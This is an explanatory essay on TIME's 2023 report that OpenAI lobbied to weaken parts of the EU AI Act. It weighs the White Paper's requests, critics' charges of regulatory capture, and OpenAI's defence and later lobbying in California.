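# TIME's 2023 report on OpenAI's lobbying over the EU AI Act, and the charge of regulatory capture

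## What TIME reported and what OpenAI asked for

In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published by TIME on 20 June 2023, Perrigo (2023) found that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had pressed European Union officials to soften parts of the draft AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Those parts would have put duties on OpenAI's own products. The findings drew on documents that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had released under freedom of information rules. When the report came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was touring world capitals and calling for AI regulation. Critics took the documents as a sign of regulatory capture, in which industry influence on policymakers leads to policy that goes against the public interest. OpenAI replied that it had commented at the officials' request.

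The documents TIME obtained bear mostly on whether OpenAI sought weaker rules, and less on whether its lobbying changed the law. Even if OpenAI sought weaker rules and its lobbying changed the law, "regulatory capture" might not be the right term.

### The Act's risk categories and its drafts

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. Its rules depend on how dangerous a use of AI is, and Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, distinguish four levels. The law bans some practices, such as social scoring. A company may sell a high-risk system only if it meets strict duties on matters such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. Limited-risk systems carry transparency duties, and minimal-risk systems carry none. Annex III lists many of the high-risk uses, including some in education and employment.

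This approach assumes that every system has a purpose that can be looked up in the list. A program for sorting job applications has such a purpose, but GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released ten months before the proposal, did not, as Boine and Rolnick (2023) point out in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*. A customer could use it to summarise a report, translate a letter or rank job applicants. Legislators therefore had to decide whether to put the burden on the maker of such general-purpose AI, because someone might put it to a high-risk use, or on the company that did so. Microsoft and Google had lobbied to put it on the company that applies the AI, and Perrigo groups OpenAI with them.

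The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, each worked out its own version. Slovenia, France and the Czech Republic led the Council's drafting in turn during their six-month presidencies (Council of the EU, *Fourth Presidency compromise text*, 2022). The French presidency brought general-purpose AI within the law. In May 2022, according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), it removed Slovenian wording on the subject and added Articles 4a to 4c, which covered general-purpose systems that "may be used" as high-risk ones. Boine and Rolnick write that lawmakers discovered the gap in the law's coverage of general-purpose AI when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, but the French articles came six months earlier. OpenAI wrote its comments with those articles in mind.

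The Council settled its position on the AI Act in December 2022. Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, with separate duties for "foundation models", its term for powerful models trained on large amounts of data. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session, and Parliament approved the result on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, as Gstrein and colleagues recount. The Council approved it on 21 May, and the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.

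Perrigo wrote in TIME that several of OpenAI's proposals had made their way into the "final text" of the law, by which he meant Parliament's text of 14 June 2023. The title page of the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) labels that text a first reading, and a footnote refers the matter back to committee for negotiations with the other institutions. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023), a survey of the documents before the negotiators that December, lists Parliament's amendments alongside the Commission's proposal and the Council's version. Perrigo did mention that a last round of talks lay ahead, but readers who take "final" literally will think he compared OpenAI's requests with the law, when he compared them with Parliament's negotiating position.

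### The meetings and the anonymous source

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, which Perrigo quotes, they wanted officials to clarify the risk framework and asked how they could help. They were concerned that the Act would count general-purpose systems as high-risk, and "worried that more systems, by default, would be categorized as high-risk". The wording is an official's, not OpenAI's, but it shows that the company had these concerns three months before it sent its written comments.

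The evidence for how officials interpreted the meeting is weaker, because it comes from a single Commission source who spoke to Perrigo anonymously. According to this source, officials came away thinking that OpenAI, like other big technology companies, feared "overregulation" that could hurt innovation. In OpenAI's favor, the source also said that its staff acknowledged the risks and said they were doing all they could about them, but did not explicitly claim that this entitled the company to lighter rules. The source also said that "OpenAI did not tell us what good regulation should look like." Nothing that Perrigo quotes from the record confirms or contradicts the officials' impression or the details in OpenAI's favor.

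The June meeting, which Perrigo describes as the first in Brussels, was probably not the first contact between OpenAI and the Commission. Margarida da Silva filed her own request for records of their dealings, and the files the Commission eventually released, *Exchanges with OpenAI*, include a record of a meeting on 13 April 2022, which TIME does not mention. The file on the June meeting is dated the 16th, one day after the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), the consolidated French draft.

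In September 2022 OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page White Paper on the Act, which TIME published in full alongside its article. The paper is the strongest evidence in the story because it is in OpenAI's own words, and it includes draft legal text for two of the company's five requests. The contrast between OpenAI's private lobbying and its public appeals for regulation is real, but less neat than the headline suggests. The paper predates ChatGPT and discusses GPT-3, the image generator DALL·E and the programming model Codex. Altman called for a government agency to license the most powerful AI eight months later, in testimony to the US Congress in May 2023. That same month he also criticised the Act publicly, telling reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply, though he then took this back.

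The last document records a meeting on 31 March 2023 at which OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features. An employee stressed the importance of "learning by operating", the company's phrase for releasing a model and adjusting it based on how the public uses it. OpenAI also told officials that it could adjust the model to refuse some requests, such as explaining how to make dangerous substances. Perrigo fairly objects that researchers had shown ways around such refusals. The record is weak evidence of lobbying, because OpenAI does not ask for a change to the law in the passages he quotes.

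He does not name the officials who attended. The Commission released to da Silva a record of a meeting on that date with Roberto Viola, the head of its digital department. It also released minutes of a meeting on the same date with the cabinet of Commissioner Margrethe Vestager, in response to *Meetings on the AI Act*, a request Vranken (2023) made on behalf of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory.

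### The White Paper's five requests

OpenAI praised the EU for attempting a comprehensive law, then asked for changes in five places. The most complicated request concerned the French articles. Under Article 4b of the Council of the EU draft, the provider of a general-purpose system that might be put to a high-risk use had to meet some of the high-risk duties, including risk management and technical documentation but not human oversight. The provider would check its own compliance, without an outside assessor.

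Article 4c exempted a provider from these duties if its instructions expressly excluded all high-risk uses. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". The article also required any provider that detected significant trends of misuse to take all necessary measures against it.

OpenAI believed that it qualified for the exemption but feared that it would lose it under the clause on expected misuse. It argued that the clause rewarded companies for not studying how customers might abuse their models, because such study would give a company reasons to expect misuse and so end its exemption. OpenAI proposed replacing the clause with one that exempted providers if they excluded high-risk uses, performed "periodic assessments" of possible misuse and took "reasonable mitigation measures".

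Suppose a company sells access to a language model and forbids customers to use it for choosing among job applicants, but its sales staff keep hearing from recruiters who plan to do so. Under the French draft, the ban satisfies the opening paragraph of Article 4c, but the company has sufficient reasons to expect misuse, so it loses the exemption and must meet the duties of Article 4b. Under OpenAI's wording, expecting misuse doesn't by itself end the exemption. If the company reviews the danger every few months, vets new customers and closes the accounts of recruiters it catches, it has a good claim to stay exempt, even though it still expects to miss some. If it does nothing beyond stating the ban, it loses the exemption under OpenAI's wording too.

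If the company instead had no suspicion of misuse and never checked for it, the French draft would exempt it, provided its ban was sincere, but OpenAI's wording would not. The amendment was thus harder on a careless provider and easier on one that knows of the danger and acts on it, which is how OpenAI described itself. On balance it loosened the rule in the more important case, because the maker of a widely used general model will nearly always have reason to expect some misuse, and under the French text that alone would have brought it under the duties. Much would also have depended on the meaning of "periodic" and "reasonable", which OpenAI left undefined.

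The incentive argument is also weak because a company that deliberately avoided looking for misuse would hardly meet the French requirement of good faith. OpenAI left out the words on good faith when it quoted the clause, and its amendment would have deleted them along with the rest of the clause. The amendment left the paragraph on detected misuse unchanged. TIME's article doesn't cover these drafting details. Perrigo writes only that OpenAI appeared to suggest its safety measures should keep its systems out of the high-risk category.

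TIME's report spends more space on a proposed entry in Annex III. In April 2022, the draft report of Parliament's lead committees proposed treating two kinds of generative AI as high-risk: systems for producing text that falsely appears human-written and authentic, and systems for producing deceptive audio or video of real people. OpenAI wanted the entry removed, writing that it could "inadvertently" make GPT-3 and DALL·E inherently high-risk. It said lawmakers could instead rely on Article 52, the Act's rule on disclosing artificial content, or amend it. An amended article might, for example, require providers to watermark their output or be able to confirm that a text or picture came from their system.

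The worry was reasonable for GPT-3, which produced humanlike text, although the committees had limited the entry to complex texts made with little human input, such as news articles and novels. OpenAI left that limit out when it quoted the entry. The worry was hard to justify for DALL·E, because the entry covered audio and video and DALL·E made still pictures. In both cases, OpenAI was asking to replace the full set of high-risk duties with a much lighter duty of disclosure.

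OpenAI also argued that the draft's rule on updates could delay safety fixes. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, and the draft called for a new one after any "substantial modification". OpenAI gave the example of a hate speech filter that has to keep pace with new social movements. It asked lawmakers to exempt changes made for safety that the provider did not reasonably expect to harm anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights. If the provider later had reason to think that such harm had occurred or was likely, it would have to withdraw the change and pass a new assessment before restoring it.

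TIME's summary of this request left out the duty to withdraw. TIME also wrote that "E.U. officials" would carry out the assessment, but for general-purpose systems the Council of the EU draft prescribed an internal check by the provider. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that, as a provider of general-purpose systems, it might not need a conformity assessment at all, and that its concern was for high-risk applications that it or its customers might build. The request therefore looks modest. Its weakness is that the provider would judge, at least at first, whether a change was harmless.

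OpenAI asked for narrower entries on education and employment in Annex III. The draft covered AI for "recruitment or selection", including advertising vacancies, and AI for "assessing students". OpenAI pointed out that the first phrase could cover a customer who used GPT-3 to help people write job descriptions, and the second could cover a teacher who used it to draft exam questions. Its replacement text would have covered systems that evaluate students' performance and systems that "make decisions" about a person's suitability for a job, about promotion or dismissal, or about access to a school or training course. It would have kept exam-grading software in the high-risk category but excluded software that suggests questions for a person to edit.

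Perrigo calls these changes carve-outs and reports both examples. He does not report that OpenAI agreed, in the same passage, that AI should count as high-risk when an employer uses it to make direct hiring decisions or as a primary input to them, or that OpenAI said it would not support using GPT-3 to determine who is eligible for a job. These omissions make the request look broader than it was. But OpenAI's proposed wording was also narrower than the principle it had just accepted, because it omitted reliance on AI as a primary input. The wording did name screening and evaluating candidates, so it might cover a program that scores applicants for a human recruiter. But the program's maker might argue that the recruiter, not the program, makes the decision.

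OpenAI's remaining request, which TIME's article omits, was for a quick way to add uses to Annex III and remove them. OpenAI expected new high-risk uses to emerge as AI improved and backed a speedy procedure for adding them. It also welcomed a Czech proposal of July 2022 to let the Commission delete entries by delegated act, which doesn't require a new law. The French draft already let the Commission add entries this way but not remove them, so the new power OpenAI endorsed was the power to shorten the list.

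## The critics' case that this was regulatory capture

OpenAI's critics argued that the company had called for regulation in public, asked officials in private for lighter duties, and then got much of what it asked for in the text that Parliament adopted in June 2023. In their view, OpenAI wanted credit for supporting regulation without having to comply with the specific rules that would have covered its products.

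### The match with Parliament's text

Perrigo noted that Parliament's text lacked wording from earlier drafts of the Act that suggested general-purpose AI was inherently high-risk. It gave providers of foundation models a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks, preventing illegal output and disclosing whether they had trained on copyrighted material. It also omitted the Annex III entry on generative AI, which OpenAI had wanted removed. Parliament also added an exemption to the high-risk category. Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at the digital rights group Access Now who read the White Paper at TIME's request, said this exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI", because it excluded systems that merely help a person to decide.

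Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, also read the paper for TIME. "They got what they asked for," she said. In her view, OpenAI had used AI's benefits to the public "to mask their financial interest in watering down the regulation". Chander had good reason to suspect that motive, since the rules would have covered OpenAI's own products, but a company that sincerely thought the rules were badly drafted could have made the same requests. Her stronger point is that the changes matched OpenAI's requests, though this does not prove that the lobbying caused them.

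Leufer took the message of OpenAI's White Paper to be "trust us to self-regulate". In it, OpenAI wrote that it prohibited images of specific individuals, told users that they were dealing with an AI, and was developing tools to detect AI-made pictures. It called this approach "industry-leading", then objected that the Act might treat all its general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. Leufer said that OpenAI boasts about its safety work but refuses when someone proposes to make that work a "regulatory floor".

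This objection is serious, because a company that already takes precautions should lose little if the law requires them. It is also slightly unfair, since OpenAI's redraft of Article 4c would have exempted only companies that regularly checked for misuse and took reasonable steps against it. Companies that did less would have faced the duties of Article 4b. But the conditions for exemption were considerably less demanding than the duties they would have replaced.

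### The wider lobbying campaign

In November 2023, while the EU institutions were still negotiating, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* described OpenAI as a newcomer among the top lobbyists on AI. Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce had by far the most meetings with members of Parliament. The technology sector's lobbying budgets had grown from 97 million euros in 2021 to 113 million. In 2025, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than 35 million euros on influencing EU technology rules, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*.

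Members of Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023 up to mid-October, 185 of them with companies and trade associations. Industry's share was two-thirds, up from 56% in 2019 to 2022, while civil society groups had about one meeting in ten. The imbalance was greater at the Commission, where senior officials held 97 meetings on AI, of which 84 were with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics. In 2024, an interviewee quoted a later count to researchers, in which industry's share of high-level Commission meetings in 2023 was 77%.

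The Observatory based its parliamentary figures on meetings that members had registered and whose title or related field mentioned AI. It then sorted the lobbyists using public information. A small European manufacturer counts as industry just as Google does, and unregistered meetings are not counted. The figures measure access, not what the lobbyists asked for or whether anyone agreed.

Seven of the 277 meetings were with OpenAI. Four of those took place in March 2023, the busiest month, when members were proposing obligations for general-purpose AI. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, told the Observatory that OpenAI had demonstrated ChatGPT to her, assured her that it was doing all it could to make AI safe, and called for "flexibility". Her on-the-record account resembles what TIME's anonymous source said about the June 2022 meeting in Brussels.

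The Observatory concluded that the lobbying appeared to have worked, because in the following months Parliament stopped proposing high-risk duties for all general-purpose AI. Chander complained to the Observatory that Parliament's position covered foundation models only "to a limited extent". But the companies still thought the new duties on foundation models were too heavy, and the Observatory itself describes how Altman and the heads of Google and Microsoft came to Europe to argue against them.

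The Observatory's Bram Vranken broadened the charge of hypocrisy in *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, writing that the companies publicly called for regulation but privately "fiercely resisted any form of regulation of foundation models". His own organisation's documents show milder resistance. Google wanted rules for the most capable foundation models when companies deployed them for high-risk uses, and Microsoft welcomed Parliament's approach as "more targeted" while asking to drop references to independent experts. Both wanted narrower rules, which is also the fairest description of what OpenAI sought in its White Paper.

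### Why critics thought the public would lose

If the maker of a general-purpose system has no high-risk duties, those duties fall on the businesses that build on it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, argued against this arrangement in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), four months before the White Paper. The institute based its paper partly on work by ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI.

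For example, a startup that builds exam-grading software on a large language model would have to show that its system meets the Act's requirements, because grading is a high-risk use. But the startup did not choose the model's training data and may be unable to examine or correct what the model learned. Researchers had found an anti-Muslim bias in one general-purpose system, and the institute warned that a single flaw of this kind could affect hundreds of applications. Each customer would have to look for the flaw separately, although the model's maker is better placed to find it and could fix it once for everyone.

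ALLAI added that technical help from the maker would not solve the problem, because the startup would still bear full responsibility for any damage, without a proper way to seek redress from the maker. Small firms might then stop using the best models, leaving new products to be developed mainly by the companies that own those models. ALLAI therefore wanted makers to meet the high-risk requirements as far as possible and to pass an assessment by an outside body. This was stricter than the French draft, which relied on an internal check.

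The argument is strongest against Microsoft and Google, which wanted the burden to fall on the company that applies the AI. It fits OpenAI's proposal less well, because OpenAI would have had to ban high-risk uses to qualify for the exemption. A startup that respected the ban would have to find another model, so it would not inherit OpenAI's duties. The danger to the public comes from a startup that ignores the ban. OpenAI could keep its exemption if it had taken reasonable precautions, and the pupils whose exams the startup's software grades would depend on a firm that was already breaking its contract.

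Critics also objected to letting companies judge their own products. During the final negotiations, the Commission proposed a filter that would let providers decide that a system on the high-risk list posed no significant risk. The Observatory reports that more than a hundred civil society organisations called this a dangerous loophole, and that Parliament's lawyers thought it gave providers too much discretion. OpenAI's request on safety updates would have given providers similar freedom to judge whether a change was harmless, though OpenAI had not asked for the filter itself.

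### Two forms of capture

The 2024 paper *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry's influence on policymakers. This definition excludes failed lobbying and bad laws that companies had no part in. It also excludes changes that serve the public, even if a company got exactly what it asked for. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as desirable, because companies know things about their technology that regulators need to learn.

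In the classic theory of regulatory capture, which goes back to the economist George Stigler in 1971, established firms support strict rules, such as licensing requirements, because these rules keep out new competitors. *Against AI regulatory capture*, a 2026 column in The Alpena News, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former US airline regulator, which in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier (major airline). Later scholars widened the theory to include capture by weak rules, in which companies obtain rules that protect the public too little, or no rules at all.

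The documents that TIME obtained are relevant to the kind of capture in which a company gets the rules weakened. Most of OpenAI's requests would have reduced the duties of every provider, including its rivals. The closest to an entry barrier is the condition in its redraft of Article 4c that a provider take "reasonable mitigation measures" to keep its exemption. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download might have had trouble showing that it met this condition, because it cannot watch for misuse and close a customer's account as a company that sells access can. Even so, the amendment as a whole made the exemption easier to keep, and nothing that Perrigo quotes from the documents suggests that OpenAI was trying to hold back competitors.

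### The licensing proposal

Many commentators accused OpenAI of seeking entry barriers. They had in mind Altman's call for licensing in his testimony to Congress, because a licence is the standard example in Stigler's theory. Wei and colleagues observe that most people who write about AI policy use "regulatory capture" in his sense. The economic argument is that tests, paperwork and lawyers cost a large company little relative to its sales but can ruin a small one.

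The Washington Examiner's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the firms they mean to regulate, which produces guardrails that "double as moats". The article compares AI rules with the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, and argues that the law entrenched big banks because they could afford compliance departments. The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, sees the same danger in AI safety laws that outside advocates promote.

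The argument was still current in September 2026. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wanted the US government to regulate AI without leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, rejected the term and preferred "regulatory robbery". He argued that companies don't need to capture rules when big business is "the father of the regulations". He has a point about the word "capture", which suggests that somebody independent was in charge to begin with. But his description doesn't fit the AI Act, which the Commission proposed a year before its earliest known meeting with OpenAI.

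It is uncertain how much a licence would protect OpenAI. Competition came up in only three of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues held with policy experts, and two of those three experts doubted the theory. One said that AI companies were not yet seeking protection through regulation because they had not yet commercialised their products successfully, a reason that would no longer apply once they did. The other, an economist, thought that regulatory barriers made no difference compared with "billion-dollar training runs". That argument is persuasive for a licence limited to the most powerful systems, which is what Altman proposed, but a licence that also covered smaller models would do more to keep out newcomers.

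Some of the accusers had interests of their own. Wei and colleagues question whether companies are sincere when they complain of capture and stand to benefit from the complaint. One of their examples is Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has promised to donate to political candidates who oppose what it considers misguided regulation.

Both charges against OpenAI can be true if they concern different rules. A company may want light obligations in Europe for the products it already sells, and a licensing requirement in the United States for more powerful systems that its rivals have not yet built. A single rule could sometimes serve both purposes. A former congressional staffer told Wei that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, which spares them new spending and forces competitors to meet the same standard.

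But showing that OpenAI could profit from each position is not enough. If strict rules count as a barrier to rivals and lenient rules as a failure to protect people, critics can accuse the company of capture whatever it asks for, and the word no longer helps anyone decide which laws to oppose. Critics need evidence of the harm alleged in each case. They would have to show that the AI Act protects people too little, and that a licensing law, which Altman's testimony only proposed, would keep rivals out without improving safety enough to justify it.

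### Two studies of capture in AI policy

Research on AI policy gives more support to the fear of weak rules than to the fear of entry barriers. Wei conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American congressional staff, academics and employees of think tanks and advocacy groups. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Most also believed that US policy on general-purpose AI did not yet reflect capture, though many worried about how much influence the companies had.

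Interviewees named agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. They chose from a table of mechanisms that Wei showed them, so the counts partly reflect what was on the list. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited part of it through people they knew. Since the questions concerned American policy, the study can't show whether companies captured the AI Act. One interviewee from a European think tank mentioned attempts to weaken the Act through a broad exemption for open-source models and a higher computing threshold for advanced ones, but neither was among the White Paper's requests. Wei and colleagues cite Perrigo's 2023 reporting when they observe that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

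In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, political donations, breaking existing laws and exaggerating what AI can do, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They found 249 instances across 89 of the articles. The most common justification they recorded was that regulation stifles innovation.

Those numbers are weak evidence of how often capture happens. The researchers took 25 of the 100 articles from their colleagues' collection of articles about capture. The other 75 came from Reuters and from periods around AI summits and the AI Act negotiations. Two people read each article separately. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35, and they settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure the extent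 of capture, and that their results do not show whether the mechanisms affected any regulation.

The paper's references include the Observatory's report and the study by Wei and colleagues, but not TIME's report on OpenAI. The Reuters articles begin in October 2023, four months after TIME's story, and the paper does not list the other 25 articles. Under the paper's definitions, the White Paper would count as lobbying, and therefore as a mechanism of capture, even if no official had changed the law because of it.

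## OpenAI's response and the case in its defence

In a short statement to TIME, an OpenAI spokesperson said that European policymakers had asked for the company's views, so in September 2022 it had described how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and commented on the then-current draft of the Act. The spokesperson added that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then, that OpenAI had spoken publicly about the technology's advancing capabilities, and that it still supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

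OpenAI did not deny that it had asked for lighter duties. It also did not name the officials who invited its comments, or say whether they wanted draft amendments or only an account of how it managed its models. The invitation is plausible, because OpenAI had asked at the June 2022 meeting how it could help, and TIME's anonymous source complained that it had not explained what good regulation would look like. But an invitation explains only why OpenAI wrote to officials, not why it wanted the duties reduced. The spokesperson avoided the question of whether OpenAI's own views had changed by pointing out that the draft had.

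The spokesperson also told TIME that OpenAI had supported the late introduction of "foundation models" as a separate category. This counts in the company's favour, because Parliament attached duties to the category that were not in the Commission's original proposal. Perrigo does not report when OpenAI expressed this support, or whether it also supported the duties. Supporting them would have been a small concession if the alternative was the longer list of duties for high-risk systems.

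### Who can see how a model is used

A better defence than the statement begins with the Act itself, which ties most duties to how a system is used. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote in the White Paper. An employer who ranks job applicants with GPT-3 creates the risk and knows the circumstances, while OpenAI may know nothing about the job or the applicants.

American officials made the same argument a month later in the *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022), an unofficial position paper on the Czech presidency's draft. The provider of a high-risk system has to keep identifying and reducing risks for as long as the system is in use. The officials objected that a general-purpose provider may have "limited visibility" of later uses and their context, which would make this duty burdensome and "in some cases impossible". They wanted the law to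 separate the original maker's responsibilities from those of the companies that build high-risk systems on its work, and to consider how much control each provider has.

According to Euractiv's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules*, the paper went to the Commission and selected governments, and repeated much of the wording of American comments from that March. Washington was therefore making its case months before OpenAI sent the White Paper. It had its own interest in the outcome, since many of the leading providers were American and the officials wrote openly of their concern about barriers to transatlantic trade. Still, the argument cannot be dismissed as one OpenAI invented for its own convenience.

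This argument fits OpenAI less well than it fits some other developers. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman, the chief executive, explained that OpenAI offered its most capable models through its own services, which let it monitor for misuse and act on it. The company used both automated detection and human review. A developer that publishes a model for download cannot monitor its customers in this way. If duties should fall on whoever has control, as the U.S. government proposed, OpenAI had a weaker claim to relief than most developers.

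Mozilla (2022), the maker of the Firefox browser, took a middle position that November, arguing that it "does not work" to put the key obligations only on providers or only on the companies that adapt their systems. Under the Commission's original proposal, a company that adapted a general-purpose system would have taken on all the provider's responsibilities. Dean Ball, a researcher at the market-oriented Mercatus Center, later used fraud to illustrate the problem with regulating only uses. If criminals use an AI system to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police must pursue each case, while the developer, who might have blocked them all, has little obligation to try. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) still gives use-based rules a place, but argues that developers must share responsibility. The argument from use supports a division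 of duties, and OpenAI's proposed exemption, with its conditions on monitoring misuse, would have left the provider a rather small share.

### Licences for the most capable models

Much of the charge of hypocrisy rests on Altman's appearance before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. In his written testimony, he recommended that the government consider licensing or registration for models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities". He also wrote that companies working on the most powerful models should test them internally and externally before release and publish the results. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether tools like OpenAI's should need a licence, Altman answered, "We've been calling for this," according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. He also said OpenAI would be "enthusiastic" about a new agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, thought the government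 should build on what it already had.

None of this contradicts the White Paper's position on GPT-3. Altman's threshold was based on a model's capabilities, whereas the Act's high-risk list was based on how people use it. Someone can consistently think that a future model capable of helping to make a biological weapon should need a licence, and that a language model from 2020 should not carry high-risk duties just because somebody might use it to grade an exam.

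The defence cannot show that European officials had heard the stricter half of this view. None of the White Paper's five requests was for a licence or for tougher rules on advanced models, so "we've been calling for this" is hard to apply to Brussels. The written testimony also left the threshold undefined, so readers could not tell whether any product OpenAI then sold would have needed a licence.

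### Altman's criticism of the Act in May 2023

The White Paper predates both ChatGPT and Altman's testimony, which supports OpenAI's defence up to a point. A company that came to favour regulation as its technology improved would deserve no blame for having been less keen before.

Altman's remarks in London on 24 May 2023 suggest that OpenAI still objected to the high-risk category after the change. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* that Altman had "a lot" of criticisms of the draft, mainly about that category, which might have covered ChatGPT and GPT-4. Altman said OpenAI would try to comply, but "if we can't, we'll cease operating", because there were "technical limits to what's possible". He called the law "not inherently flawed" and said the details mattered.

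The same day, Altman told Reuters that the current draft "would be overregulating, but we have heard it's going to get pulled back". DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) quotes this remark and the reply from Thierry Breton, the European commissioner for the internal market, who said that the rules protected citizens and "cannot be bargained". Altman withdrew the threat on 26 May, writing that OpenAI had "no plans to leave", but he did not retract his criticism of the draft.

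These remarks weaken the defence in one respect, because GPT-4 was OpenAI's most advanced model and Altman was no longer only protecting an old system from unsuitable rules. He could still reply that he preferred a licence to the Act's high-risk duties, and so disagreed only about the kind of strict rule. But he was complaining that Europe might over-regulate eight days after he had asked Congress for regulation.

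In another respect, Altman's remarks in the London interview help him, because they contradict the picture of a company that praised regulation in public and attacked it only in private. Anyone following the news knew four weeks before TIME's report that OpenAI wanted the high-risk rules loosened. TIME provided valuable information by revealing that the company had been pressing for this since 2022, and what wording it wanted.

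### Advice and barriers to competition

Officials who write rules for a technical product need to hear from the people who make it. OpenAI warned, for example, that a new conformity assessment might delay a safety fix, which officials might not have thought of themselves. If they asked for the White Paper, refusing would have helped nobody. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, advice becomes capture only if it leads to policy that harms the public.

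Regulators' need for advice can also lead to capture. Ball observes that capture "need not be a corrupt" process and often grows out of ordinary contact. In complicated technical fields, companies know much more than their regulators, who find it hard not to defer to them. A regulator's best protection is a second opinion, and in 2022 officials had several on general-purpose AI, including those of Mozilla and the Future of Life Institute. It is doubtful that officials gave these opinions equal attention, given how heavily industry dominated the Commission's meetings on AI the following year.

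Ball more directly counters the accusation that OpenAI wanted to shut out competitors. He writes that technology companies have seldom lobbied in recent decades for "regulatory moats" to keep out rivals. He worries more that groups threatened by AI, such as lawyers, universities and the healthcare industry, would use a central regulator to slow it down. For example, they might get the regulator to require that a licensed professional review an AI system's output.

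Ball gives little evidence for the claim about moats. In a footnote he adds that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules rather than sought new ones, and cites Lina Khan's study of how Amazon grew by working around antitrust law. Even if this is generally true, Altman departed from the pattern when he asked for licensing, so the industry's past behaviour is a poor guide to his motives. The claim about moats also does not address the complaint that the White Paper best supports, that OpenAI wanted weaker rules.

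### OpenAI's record in California, 2024 and 2025

The sincerity of OpenAI's calls for regulation became easier to judge in 2024, when the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to test some frontier models, the most capable of their time, before release. Altman had recommended a similar requirement to Congress. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener dated 21 August, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and competition with China. It also argued that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and that companies might leave California.

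Senator Scott Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, objected to state enforcement because he thought federal agencies had more expertise, but did not criticise the safety requirements themselves. Wiener called the prediction of departures from California a "tired argument" because the bill would have applied to any company serving Californians, wherever it had its headquarters, according to Fortune (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by Wiener's office, called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations".

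A preference for federal rules is consistent with Altman's testimony to Congress. But Congress had passed no such rules, so opposing the state's rules meant having none for the time being. The federal bills that Kwon endorsed would have given the US AI Safety Institute congressional backing, widened access to research resources and paid for AI education. As he described them, none would have required developers to test models before release.

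OpenAI then moved further from its 2023 position. Altman testified again in May 2025 and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, described his testimony as "worlds away" from the earlier one and noted the absence of references to safety. She acknowledged, however, that senators had called the hearing to discuss competition with China.

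In August 2025 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state AI rules if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code and had committed to federal testing of its models, so it could have satisfied the state through those existing commitments.

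Lehane also wanted California to exempt small developers from burdensome rules. In a post about the letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) explained that "large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". A company trying to keep out newcomers would be unlikely to ask for such an exemption. Like the White Paper, the letter is evidence that OpenAI wanted lighter obligations, and it does not support the theory that the company sought barriers to entry.

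### The turn of 2026

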